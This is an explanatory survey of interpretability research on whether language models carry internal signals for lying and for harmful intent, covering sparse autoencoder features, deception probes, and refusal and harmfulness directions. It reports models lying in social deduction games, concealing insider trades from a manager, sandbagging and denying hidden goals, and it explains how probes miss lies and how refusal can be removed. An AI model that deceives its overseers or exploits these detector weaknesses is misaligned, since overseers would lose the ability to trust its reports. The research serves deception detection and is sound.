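A topic feature is active when a text is about deception. The imagined feature in the letting agency's model was a topic feature, because it responded to news reports about fraud but not to the model's own reply about the damp. An act feature would be active when the model itself is deceiving someone. A topic feature may well be inactive during a lie, because a convincing lie reads like an honest statement.

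Some features respond both to discussion of a thing and to examples of it. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active on discussions of security vulnerabilities and on code that contained them. Templeton and colleagues hoped that features for other safety concerns might generalise in the same way, so that an autoencoder trained on abstract discussion would catch real instances. Deception is a harder case because a vulnerability can be found by reading the code, but whether a sentence is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Researchers therefore have to examine a model while it lies to find out whether a feature responds to the act of lying.

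### Testing the features on models that lie

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, based their test on the board game Secret Hitler. Five players are secretly divided into two factions, and the smaller faction wins if its leader becomes president. The prompt gives the model the role of this leader and a prewritten record of five rounds. In the sixth round, other players ask the model directly which faction it belongs to. Lying is against the rules, but the new president can forgive it, and telling the truth would probably lose the model the game.

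All 38 models tested lied at least once. Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10. The lies were not entirely spontaneous, because the prompt told the models to play ruthlessly to win, but it didn't tell them to lie. Some models wrote out their reasons for lying. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that nobody could verify its faction, so it could claim to belong to the other one.

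The researchers ran a shortened version of the game on Google's Gemma 2. They used Gemma Scope, a public set of autoencoders for that model, and searched its automatic feature labels for words such as "deception" and "manipulation". Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active. They got similar results when Gemma, rather than lying itself, read records of the insider-trading test in which GPT-4 hid its trades from its manager.

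This is weak evidence against the sensitivity of those four features, because DeLeeuw and colleagues reported no rates, and in an appendix they described two of the four as "consistently flagged" without making clear what had flagged them. It also does not rule out a sensitive deception feature elsewhere in Gemma, because they used an autoencoder with about 16,000 features and looked only at those whose labels matched their search.

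They then tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, from lying. They renamed the factions Snails and Slugs to remove the politics, and adjusted more than 100 hand-picked features, one of them labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods". The tool, from the interpretability company Goodfire, allowed settings from −1 (fully suppressed) to +1 (maximum). With this feature at either extreme, the model still falsely claimed to be a Snail. Suppressing a feature about bananas, by contrast, did keep the model from mentioning bananas. There were three exceptions:

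- Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie, but left the model barely coherent.
- Maximising a feature for linking words in formal declarations made the model confess in the manner of a public apology.
- Maximising a feature for people falling for trickery made the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't.

The last of these is some evidence of causation. The rest suggests that no single one of these features is necessary for the lie, although DeLeeuw and colleagues gave no trial counts here either. They also acknowledged that a feature involved in lying might be necessary for playing the game at all. In that case, the incoherent outputs may have come from switching off the right feature.

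In a further experiment that did not rely on the labels, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts that invited insider trading and compared its average activations when it traded with those when it refused. The two groups formed separate clusters in plots of all the features together, but the features that differed most had labels such as "Financial trading transactions" and "Securities market regulation". Because the experiment compared trading with refusing, it did not test for concealment. The researchers also did not report how accurately the method would classify new cases.

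Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, obtained better results with another game. Five crewmates carry out tasks on a spaceship while two impostors try to kill them, and at meetings the players discuss whom to throw out. The impostors usually have to lie to survive. The researchers again used Goodfire's features for Llama 3.3 70B, but chose them by behaviour instead of by label. They took ten features that differed strongly between answers under a prompt to pretend to be honest and answers under a prompt to pretend to be dishonest. Then they measured how well each one separated impostors from crewmates in the game:

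| Label | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud, or deceptive behavior | 0.675 |
| Descriptions of deceptive or misleading claims in harmful content | 0.638 |
| The assistant explaining its inability to deceive or have human cognitive capabilities | 0.526 |
| Four other features concerning honesty, humility or giving information | 0.500 each |
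| Contexts involving deception, lying, or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

The feature labelled as the act of deceiving did much better than those labelled as discussions or descriptions of deception, as we would expect if the model represents the act separately from the topic. The lowest-ranked feature was more active in crewmates than in impostors. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggested that it might respond to the analysis of deception, which crewmates do when they try to identify the impostor.

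An AUROC of 0.967 on a game that played no part in choosing the feature is the strongest evidence in these studies for both sensitivity and specificity. However, it measures how well the feature identifies a player's role, and an impostor isn't always lying. Impostors sometimes tell the truth to gain trust. Their prompts also call them impostors and tell them to choose their words carefully, so a feature could score well by responding to the assignment. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso accepted that the methods they tested might work for uninteresting reasons of this kind. (They also trained supervised probes for lying, on a different model.)

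Steering provided no evidence that the features cause deception. Small adjustments to the best features did not change how the impostors played, and large ones made them hallucinate. The researchers therefore could not use the study's best detector to make the model more honest.

Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, looked for a circuit instead of a single feature. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but use a sparse list of features to predict the output of one of a layer's computations from its input. This lets researchers trace how features in one layer activate features in later layers. The study used Qwen3-4B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In each of 100 prompts, the system message gave the model a random string and said in some form that it had to stay hidden, and the user then asked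 for the string.

The researchers started from words such as "hidden" and "confidential" and followed the connections forward to features labelled with ideas like concealment or negation. They kept a feature if steering with it changed whether the model revealed the string, which left 112 features. The ten most frequent each appeared in 55 to 95% of the prompts.

Steering meant adding or subtracting five times a feature's current strength. Subtracting this amount from all ten features made the model reveal the string in every case where it had withheld it. Adding it made the model withhold the string in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but reveal the string in half of the cases where it had withheld it. Because adding often had the opposite of its intended effect, it was probably disrupting the model as well as steering it.

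Two features, "secrets/confidentiality" and "Obscuring information", had the most connections to the others. Suppressing just these two released the string every time, while suppressing pairs of the other eight released it 45.8% of the time on average across all 28 pairs. The comparison features all came from the same list of 112 features, each of which had already changed an answer. Lim and colleagues didn't test unrelated features, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect any strong disturbance would have produced.

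A bigger problem is that the study defines deception as withholding information on explicit instruction. A model that declines to reveal a password is following its instructions, and the user need not end up believing anything false. The results are therefore evidence that these features help cause the model to keep a secret. Suppressing them may lead the model to reveal the password only because it no longer registers that the password is secret. The study doesn't test specificity, since the researchers never checked how the features behave in other kinds of text.

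Secrecy features recur across these studies. One made Claude 3 Sonnet plan a lie, another was the only feature reliably active in Gemma's game, and a third was central to the Qwen circuit. Secrecy features may be a better sign of strategic deception than features that represent lying as a topic. But the Gemma and Qwen prompts mention secrets or hiding, so the features may only have been responding to those words.

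### Why the labels and the lies don't match

The simplest explanation for the inactive features is that they represent deception as a topic. Templeton and colleagues trained their autoencoders on general text that included no chat-format conversations like those Claude has with users. This material contains many stories about liars but relatively little text in which the writer is recognizably lying. An autoencoder learns features that help it reconstruct what is common in its training data, so it may learn features for the topic of deception without learning any for the act of lying.

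The labels may also be too coarse or wrong. Templeton and colleagues called the same feature "treacherous turns" in one place and "people exposing their true goals after a triggering event" in another. The second label is broad enough to include a surprise marriage proposal. They also listed a feature for expressions of empathy under sycophancy in one place and under deception and social manipulation in another. DeLeeuw and colleagues attributed much of their negative result to automatic labelling. The *Among Us* results are consistent with this, since scores for features with similar labels ranged from 0.182 to 0.851.

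A single concept can also be split among many narrow features. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features in Claude 3 Sonnet were for that bridge, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and landmarks in general. Deception may be split similarly, with separate features for fooling someone, misleading the public, lying about one's past and so on. Each feature would then miss most lies, and suppressing one would leave the others in place. This would explain why DeLeeuw and colleagues could sometimes stop the lie only by suppressing three features at once, although the model's incoherence is another possible explanation.

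The relevant feature may also be missing from the list or easy to overlook. Templeton and colleagues examined only the middle layer, and thought that models may spread some features across several layers. Even within a layer, the most active features are often not those with the greatest effect on the output. In one test, the model had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The feature for California was among the five that most affected the answer, but ranked 97th by activity. A researcher who reads only the most active features during a lie could miss the one responsible.

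Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing a sentence said truthfully with the same sentence said as a lie. For example, a model in the larger faction would be telling the truth if it said "I am a Liberal," while a model playing the secret leader would be lying. They could then check every feature, whatever its label, for a difference in activity between the two cases. A feature that differed might still represent only the assigned role, so they would also need examples of secret leaders telling the truth, which could come from models that lie in only some of their games.

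## Is there one internal signal for lying, or many?

Researchers train probes on labelled examples of lying and honesty, so they don't have to guess what a feature represents. If a model has one internal signal for lying, a probe trained on one kind of lie should also detect others. For example, a probe trained on false trivia should also detect the lie when the letting agency's model falsely denies that a flat has damp. Tests of this kind of transfer are the main evidence on whether a model has one signal for lying or several.

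### Directions for truth

The earliest of these probes were designed to detect truth. In 2022 Burns and colleagues found a direction for truth in a model's activations without labels, by requiring a statement and its negation to receive opposite verdicts. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a small network to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Marks and Tegmark found that a simpler probe, the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, also worked well. Zou and colleagues treated honesty as a direction that researchers could both read and use to steer the model.

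Some of these probes were tracking something other than truth. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when Levinstein and Herrmann negated the statements Azaria and Mitchell had used for training, the probes misclassified the negated versions. A probe trained only on sentences like "The sky is blue" may fail on "The sky is not green". *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) describes a remedy that Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024, which uses one direction for truth and another for polarity, meaning whether a sentence affirms or denies something. Marks and Tegmark identified another confound. True sentences are often more probable text than false ones, so a probe can seem to detect truth when it only detects how predictable a sentence is.

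### A probe for the intention to deceive

A false statement can be an honest mistake, so a probe for falsehood is not yet a probe for lying. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, aimed at the intention instead. They work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London, and built their main probe for Llama 3.3 70B as follows:

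1. They took pairs of prompts that told the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a dishonest person making statements about the world.
2. After both prompts they inserted the same true sentence as the model's reply, such as one saying that the blue whale is the largest animal on earth. They recorded the activations after layer 22 of 80, but left out the last five tokens, so that the sentence could still have ended truthfully or falsely.
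3. They used logistic regression, which searches for the weight to give each number in an activation so that the weighted sum best predicts the label. These weights are the probe's direction.
4. To score a new reply, they averaged the probe's scores over its tokens.
5. They set the threshold on Llama's replies to ordinary requests that had nothing to do with deception, at the point where 1% of those replies scored above it.

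None of the training sentences is a lie. The two versions of each sentence differ only in the instruction before it, so the researchers hoped the probe would detect an intention to finish the sentence falsely. A direction that detected only the instruction to be dishonest would fit the training data just as well.

Llama itself wrote the replies used to test the probe. GPT-4o labelled most of them as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, and the main results leave out the ambiguous ones.

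| Scenario | The deceptive replies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Llama plays a person with a reason to lie, and lies | 0.964 |
| Insider-trading report | Llama trades on an illegal tip and omits it from its report | 0.999 |
| Insider-trading confirmation | Llama's manager asks whether it knew about the merger, and it denies this | 0.974 |
| Sandbagging | Llama follows an instruction to get questions about dangerous knowledge wrong | 0.983 |

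At the 1% threshold, the probe caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive replies. The AUROC compares deceptive replies with honest ones from the same scenario, whereas the threshold was set using ordinary requests, which are easier to tell apart from anything involving deception. Many honest replies in the test scenarios also scored above the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues think the probe probably responds partly to whether the scenario concerns deception, much as the topic features found by sparse autoencoders do.

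The probe also made more specific errors. In one role-play, an employee had exaggerated his part in a project but admitted it when his manager asked for evidence. The probe scored this honest confession as high as the highest-scoring ordinary replies. In another, a student apologised for handing in an assignment late and then lied about the reason. The probe scored the lie high but the apology low, and the average came out at the 98.8th percentile of ordinary replies, just under the threshold. This can happen whenever the lie is a small part of the reply. If 20 tokens of apology score 0 and 10 tokens of lying score 3, the average is 1, which would fall below a threshold of 1.5.

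The probe's recall depends heavily on details of the method. When the researchers read activations from two layers later in the model, recall fell to nearly zero on both insider-trading tests, although the probe could still separate honest from deceptive replies reasonably well. Cooney and colleagues later rebuilt the probe and found that the released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of the average scores of whole replies. When they corrected this, recall on the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

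Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also trained a probe on the role-play scenarios. It did slightly better than the original probe on the insider-trading report and significantly worse on sandbagging. They suggest that sandbagging resembles the original training pairs because both involve an instruction to lie. GPT-4o did about as well as the main probe from the transcripts alone, because Llama lied blatantly and often wrote down its intention beforehand.

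### Lies that the standard probe ranks backwards

Liars' Bench covers a wider range of lies. It contains 72,863 lies and honest replies in seven datasets, written by four open models: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral Small 3.1 24B and Gemma 3 27B. Its standard probe uses much the same recipe as Apollo Research's. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, compare that probe, which reads layer 20 of Llama, with one that they trained in the same way on layer 40. (The seventh dataset, which the comparison leaves out, uses models trained to answer wrongly when a trigger appears.)

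| Dataset | The lie | AUROC at layer 20 | AUROC at layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | The prompt asks the model to persuade the user of something false about itself | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Instructed deception | The prompt encourages false statements about the world | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | The model hides its use of a tip | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Gender secret | A model trained to assume the user's gender denies knowing it | 0.45 | 0.52 |
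| Harm-pressure choice | The model picks a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 | 0.94 |

At layer 20, the probe does well on the three datasets where the benchmark classes the lying as encouraged, but no better than chance on the other three. Because it was trained on instructions to be dishonest, it may be detecting the encouragement. At layer 40, it tends to score false denials of knowledge higher than honest answers, but insider-trading lies lower. So a single probe of this type doesn't detect both kinds of lie at either layer.

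The make-up of the knowledge-report dataset helps explain how an AUROC can fall as low as 0.12, far below chance. Of Llama's 139 lies in the dataset, 125 are denials of knowledge, compared with only 135 of its 2,000 honest replies. Flagging every denial, without using the activations at all, would give an AUROC of 0.916. A probe that scores denials low, for whatever reason, will rank nearly all the lies below the honest replies.

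The layer-40 probe has an AUROC of 0.94 but flags none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which comes from ordinary requests. If every reply about hazardous questions scores below that threshold, the probe can rank the lies above the honest replies and still not flag any.

Some of the poor scores may reflect errors in the benchmark. Cooney and colleagues asked a model without safety restrictions to check the official answers in the harm-pressure choice dataset. The model disagreed with the official answer for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. If the official answer is wrong, a reply that contradicts it may be sincere, though the checking model also makes mistakes.

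### Matching the probe to the lie

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to find out which design choices matter most. They varied the pair of honest and dishonest prompts, the set of facts, the tokens averaged over and the layer. The choice of prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variance in the probes' AUROCs, while the layer accounted for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts accounted for 71.0%. The layer's small share applies only to the three layers tried on Gemma, and the Liars' Bench results show that the choice of layer can matter a great deal.

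Some of their prompts described particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment, exaggeration, white lies and lying under pressure. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets, and compared three ways of choosing one:

| Probe | Mean AUROC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| The original honest and dishonest prompts | 0.689 |
| The single probe that did best on average in validation | 0.721 |
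| The best probe for each dataset, from those built around kinds of deception | 0.797 |

A single universal probe improved on the original by 0.032, while probes matched to the type of lie improved on it by 0.108. Matching helped most on a part of MASK in which models lie about known facts under pressure. The original probe scored 0.374 there, and one trained on prompts about lying under pressure scored 0.697. Matching made almost no difference on the convincing game, because the original probe already scored 0.984.

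Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception is heterogeneous, and that organisations should choose probes that match the kinds of deception that worry them. But they selected the matched probes by taking the best scorer on each dataset after seeing the results. Picking the best of 23 probes separately for each of ten datasets will beat any single probe by luck alone, even if all 23 measure the same thing with some noise. Luck probably inflates the average gain, but it is unlikely to explain a gain of 0.323 on MASK. The matched probes also often beat the original probe in tests on synthetic data, where the kind of deception was known beforehand.

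### Signals that a probe misses

On nine of the ten datasets, a probe trained on part of the dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest of it. Moustafa and colleagues found a similar gap on Mistral. Their ordinary linear probe scored 0.14 on the false denials of knowledge at one depth and 0.13 at a greater depth, while a probe trained on half of that dataset scored 0.94 and 0.95 on the other half. The gap persisted when they used a probe that could multiply pairs of numbers, or one that separated truth from polarity. The best depth also varied by dataset.

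The activations therefore contain something that distinguishes the lies, but probes trained on other datasets don't detect it. It need not be a signal for lying, because a probe trained within a dataset can use any difference between that dataset's lies and its honest replies. For Llama's false denials, the wording alone is nearly enough to separate them from honest replies.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how a probe can fail even when the truth is clearly present inside the model. He gave models a secret flag, set to 0 or 1, and the task of telling an ally its true value and a rival the opposite when either asked. After reward training, Gemma 2 9B lied to the rival in every test. He then trained a probe, using only conversations with the ally, to read the flag's value from the activations just before the answer.

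Jayabahu's probe, trained on conversations with an ally, had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with a rival. This does not show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it, because a probe he trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. With an ally, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the training data cannot determine which of them the probe reads. With a rival they are always opposite (if the flag is 1, the model should say 0), so a probe that reads the answer will be wrong about the truth every time.

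The better probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled conversations with the rival, which a developer looking for unknown lies wouldn't have. The prompt also states the flag's value, so the probe may only be detecting that stated value. Jayabahu doesn't claim that this ambiguity caused the failures in other studies, but his result means a score below chance isn't evidence that a model has hidden what it knows. It also suggests that retraining probes can create apparent differences between lies. Under one system prompt, a probe he retrained for that prompt scored 0.080, while a probe carried over from another prompt scored 0.986 on the same conversations.

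*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) tests whether different kinds of deception share a signal, using Apollo Research's scenarios and a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on the role-play scored 0.706 on the insider-trading report and 0.606 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars then split the role-play activations into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and searched for a few that would improve the probe. Using 13 components for the report and 14 for sandbagging raised the scores to 0.929 and 0.832. The probe still learned its weights only from the role-play, so something in that data carries over to the other scenarios.

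This search used labelled examples from the test scenarios to choose the components. To avoid using labels, Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the texts at the extremes of each component and judge whether the contrast would apply elsewhere. The 19 components it chose raised the score on the report to 0.881, closing 78% of the gap to the search that used labels, but raised the score on sandbagging only to 0.662, closing 25%. The components that the original probe relied on most were not the ones that transferred. These results support the view that a common signal exists and that ordinary training misses it, but they come from one model and one training set, and only five components appeared in the searches for more than one scenario.

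### The same sentence, true and false

A stricter test compares a lie with an honest reply that uses exactly the same words. Al Zami and colleagues did this with the false denials of knowledge. In Llama's part of the dataset, the reply "I do not know the answer." is a lie 78 times and honest 112 times.

Researchers can compute a "persona direction" without labelled lies. They ask a model to play deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact-checker, then subtract the average activations of the honest group from those of the deceptive group. Al Zami and colleagues added characters who know something and claim not to, along with honest counterparts. On Llama, the resulting direction had a mean AUROC of 0.899 across five of the Liars' Bench datasets, compared with 0.778 for the standard method at the same layer. On Mistral and Gemma, though not on Qwen, it also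 transferred better than probes trained on a single dataset.

It worked much less well when the lies and honest denials had the same wording. On these identical denials, three persona directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721. Random directions scored up to 0.733, probably because the lies and the honest denials follow different questions, which also affect the activations. A direction built only from the new characters had appeared to work on the full dataset because it responded to denials. It flagged 88% of the lies, 95% of the honest denials and none of the honest replies that claimed knowledge.

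Al Zami and colleagues therefore built a second direction for what the model knows. They used 60 questions that a large model can certainly answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They followed every question with the same denial, so the replies could not differ. The knowledge direction is the average activation after the answerable questions minus the average after the unanswerable ones. On the identical denials, it scored 0.793 for Llama and 0.840 for Mistral, both above the range of random directions. Its score was only just above that range for Qwen and within it for Gemma, for which they had just 34 lies.

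A model that knows an answer and gives it should also score highly on the knowledge direction, so the direction is not a signal for lying. In a false denial, a model has the answer but says it doesn't, and separate directions seem to track these two things. This would explain why a probe trained on other lies can miss false denials. The evidence is limited, though. The lies and the honest denials respond to different questions, so the knowledge direction may be partly tracking the questions. On Gemma, it also ranks instructed lies backwards, with an AUROC of 0.277.

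### How many alarms would be real

Al Zami and colleagues also measured how many lies their detectors catch when the threshold lets through 99% of the honest replies in the same dataset, a harder standard than letting through 99% of ordinary requests. None of the six detectors they tested this way caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

Suppose a company uses a detector this good on the 100,000 replies in the first section's example, 100 of which are lies. The 1% false-alarm rate again produces 999 false alarms, but the detector catches only 47 lies, so only about 4.5% of its 1,046 alarms are for actual lies.

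If 100 of 100,000 replies are lies, a detector that catches 47% of the lies can wrongly flag only 47 of the 99,900 honest replies, about one in 2,100, for half of its alarms to be real. The benchmark is too small to show whether a detector achieves this. Llama's convincing game contains only 100 honest replies, so even the 1% threshold there depends on a single reply.

An alarm like this can still be useful as a filter. A flagged reply is about 45 times as likely to be a lie as a randomly chosen one, so the company could pass the 1,046 flagged replies to a slower and more expensive check. The alarm would still miss 53 of the lies.

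### Lies that come from training

Most of the lies in these studies were prompted. Cooney and colleagues compared prompted lies with lies by the model organisms they had trained to hold a hidden belief and deny it. They used balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of lies and of honest replies that a detector correctly identifies, so guessing gives 0.5.

Researchers tested a version of Apollo Research's probe and a new probe that reads a model's activations as it answers "did you lie?". They trained the new probe on models that had lied about which country a city is in and then either confessed or denied lying.

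| Detector | Balanced accuracy on prompted lies | Balanced accuracy on trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's recipe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |

AUROC fell less sharply, from 0.91 to 0.75 for the first probe and from 0.87 to 0.75 for the second. Both probes still tended to score lies above honest replies, so part of the failure comes from the threshold.

The researchers then prompted a model without this training to keep the user's gender secret, to see whether the training or the type of lie was responsible. Apollo Research's recipe failed here too, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50, so the type of lie is probably enough to make it fail. The other probe scored 0.85, which suggests that it can detect this type of lie and that training disrupted it. The same base model may therefore represent the same denial differently depending on whether it was trained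 or prompted to make it. Both probes detected prompted lies better in more capable models, but Cooney and colleagues didn't test whether this also holds for trained lies.

They suggested training on more varied examples and reading more than one layer. Hollinsworth and colleagues have since done both. Their training transcripts come from 28 families of examples, and their largest probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange. Nearly all the falsehoods in the training set contradict something earlier in the transcript. The researchers tested the probe on their two models, which both deny having a hidden goal that only one of them has. It separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995, and caught 94% of the lies while wrongly flagging 3% of the honest denials.

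This is the strongest result so far for a general signal, because the wording cannot explain it and the probe was trained on a different kind of falsehood. But only the lying model has the goal, so the comparison alone doesn't show whether the probe detects the lie or, like the knowledge direction, the model's recognition of the goal. Testing the probe on a model that has the goal and admits it would help distinguish these explanations.

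### Several signals, or one that probes find badly

A linear probe might fail to find a general signal because a model has no single direction for lying, even if it represents everything needed to recognise a lie. A lie is a mismatch between what a model believes and what it says. Suppose the belief is 0 or 1 and the answer is 0 or 1, and that the model stores each along its own direction. A linear probe that reads only these two gives the score

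a × belief + b × answer + c

The honest cases, (0, 0) and (1, 1), score c and a + b + c. The lies, (1, 0) and (0, 1), score a + c and b + c. Both pairs add up to a + b + 2c, so the two lies cannot both score above the two honest cases, whatever the values of a, b and c. Jayabahu makes the same point about recovering the truth from the answer and the listener's role. A linear probe can detect lies in general only if the model also represents the mismatch itself, or something correlated with it, such as an instruction to deceive. A larger probe could combine belief and answer itself, and so could detect lies in a model that has no feature for lying.

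The transfer results suggest that many lies share something a linear probe can detect. Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on all but one of six sets of Llama's replies and tested them on the one left out. The mean AUROC was 0.850, or 0.915 without the knowledge denials. This is hard to explain if every kind of lie has a separate signal. But four of the six sets involve prompts that encourage or order the lie, so the shared signal may partly be the model's response to being prompted to deceive.

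The evidence best supports an answer between one signal and many. Prompted lies seem to share much of their internal signal, which early probes captured inconsistently because they also learned the topic, the wording and the particular instruction. False denials of knowledge seem to involve an additional component, and lies that come from training may differ again. The success of Hollinsworth and colleagues' large probe doesn't show that there is a single signal, because a probe with many parameters and 28 families of examples could contain several detectors, each for a different kind of lie.

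The number of signals such a probe detects matters if the probe is meant to guarantee that a model isn't lying, but not if it is only used as an alarm. The tests described here can't support that guarantee, because they cover only the kinds of lie that researchers have thought to collect.

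## Does harmful intent have a feature of its own?

A model can do harm without lying, so researchers have also looked for internal signals of harmfulness. Some of the directions they have found control whether a model refuses a request, some track whether it treats the request as harmful, and others make it behave like a villain.

### Refusing a request

Chat models learn during training to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. It compared the models' activations on harmful and harmless requests and found one direction in each model that largely governed refusal. The study counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and used another model to judge whether the reply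 contained harmful content.

The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and often wrote harmful replies. When the researchers added the direction, the models refused harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that it could not provide them because yoga could be dangerous.

This is strong evidence that the direction exists and causes refusals. The results also suggest that it isn't necessary for refusal in every model, although Arditi and colleagues called it necessary. In a second test, with the models' default instructions in place, Qwen 72B complied with 78% of harmful requests after the direction was removed, while Llama 2 70B complied with 4.4%. Something else in Llama 2 was presumably still producing refusals.

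Later studies found more than one refusal direction. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues showed in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal, and that some reflect distinct mechanisms. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made on safety grounds, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is unclear. Each kind had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were more similar to one another than to the rest. Yet steering with any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every sort, including harmless ones. An analysis with sparse autoencoders suggested that this may be because all the kinds share a core of features, while each adds its own features that affect how the model words the refusal.

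A model that refuses harmful requests could still have a harmful goal of its own. For example, the letting agency's model might refuse to help a fraudster advertise a flat that doesn't exist, but lie to a tenant about damp.

### Recognising that a request is harmful

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful requests, nearly all of which the models refused, with harmless ones, which the models accepted. So the comparison couldn't show whether the direction represented refusal or harmfulness. To separate the two, researchers need cases where the model complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

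Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected harmful requests that Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B had accepted and harmless ones that they had refused. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the formatting tokens that chat systems insert between the request and the reply. At each position, they checked whether the activations for a misjudged request were more similar to those for harmful requests the model had refused or to those for harmless requests it had accepted.

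| Misjudged request | At the end of the request, it resembles | Just before the reply, it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model complies | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refuses | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

So at the end of the request the activations mostly reflected harmfulness, and just before the reply they mostly reflected the decision to refuse. Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. On Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two (1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles, −1 for opposite directions) averaged about 0.1, so they were nearly unrelated.

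Both directions could make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, steering with the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94% of the time, and steering with the refusal direction up to 100%. The harmfulness direction worked much less well on the other two models. To find out whether the directions did the same thing, the researchers designed a task in which recognising harm and refusing lead to opposite answers:

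1. They gave the model a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room.
2. They asked whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't.
3. Without steering, the model should answer "No".
4. When they steered along the harmfulness direction, the model began to answer "Certainly".
5. When they steered along the refusal direction, it generally kept answering "No".

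If the harmfulness direction only triggered refusals, it would have pushed the model towards "No", as the refusal direction did. It did not, which is good evidence that the models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, and that the representation affects what they do.

Zhao and colleagues also used the harmfulness signal as a detector. Among harmful requests that the models had wrongly accepted, it detected 94% on Llama 2, but only 59% on Llama 3 and 55% on Qwen2. Some of the misses may be cases where the model itself misjudged the request, rather than failures of the detector. Some prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards seemed to work by making a harmful request register as harmless. Others weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high.

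The researchers then fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harmfulness signal on those requests barely changed. An alarm could use this signal, because a high value followed by compliance would be suspicious. But the signal can be equally strong in a model that refuses to help with a rental scam and one that knowingly helps.

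### Probes that learn the wording

Other researchers have trained probes to flag malicious requests directly, and reported accuracies close to 100%. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) suspected that these probes responded to surface patterns. They trained probes on the final-layer activations of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and the probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new requests from the datasets they had learned from.

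The probes did much worse on malicious requests from datasets they weren't trained on. Probes trained on a dataset called ForbiddenQuestions flagged between 0% and 7.5% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. Random guessing would have flagged about half, so these probes must have learned something that made them classify nearly all of HarmBench as harmless. They may have learned to tell questions from instructions, since the harmless examples in their training data came from a set of instructions.

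Three further tests support the view that the probes relied on wording. A simple classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases, not a language model's activations, was 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets, with most results above 95%. GPT-4o then rewrote malicious requests to be harmless while keeping their structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten requests. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions to change their structure too, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

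Wang, Wei and colleagues concluded that the probes don't detect harmfulness. That conclusion holds for these probes, but the models may still represent harmfulness in a way the probes missed. The deception probe that Yoo and Skapars studied missed more general directions available in the same activations.

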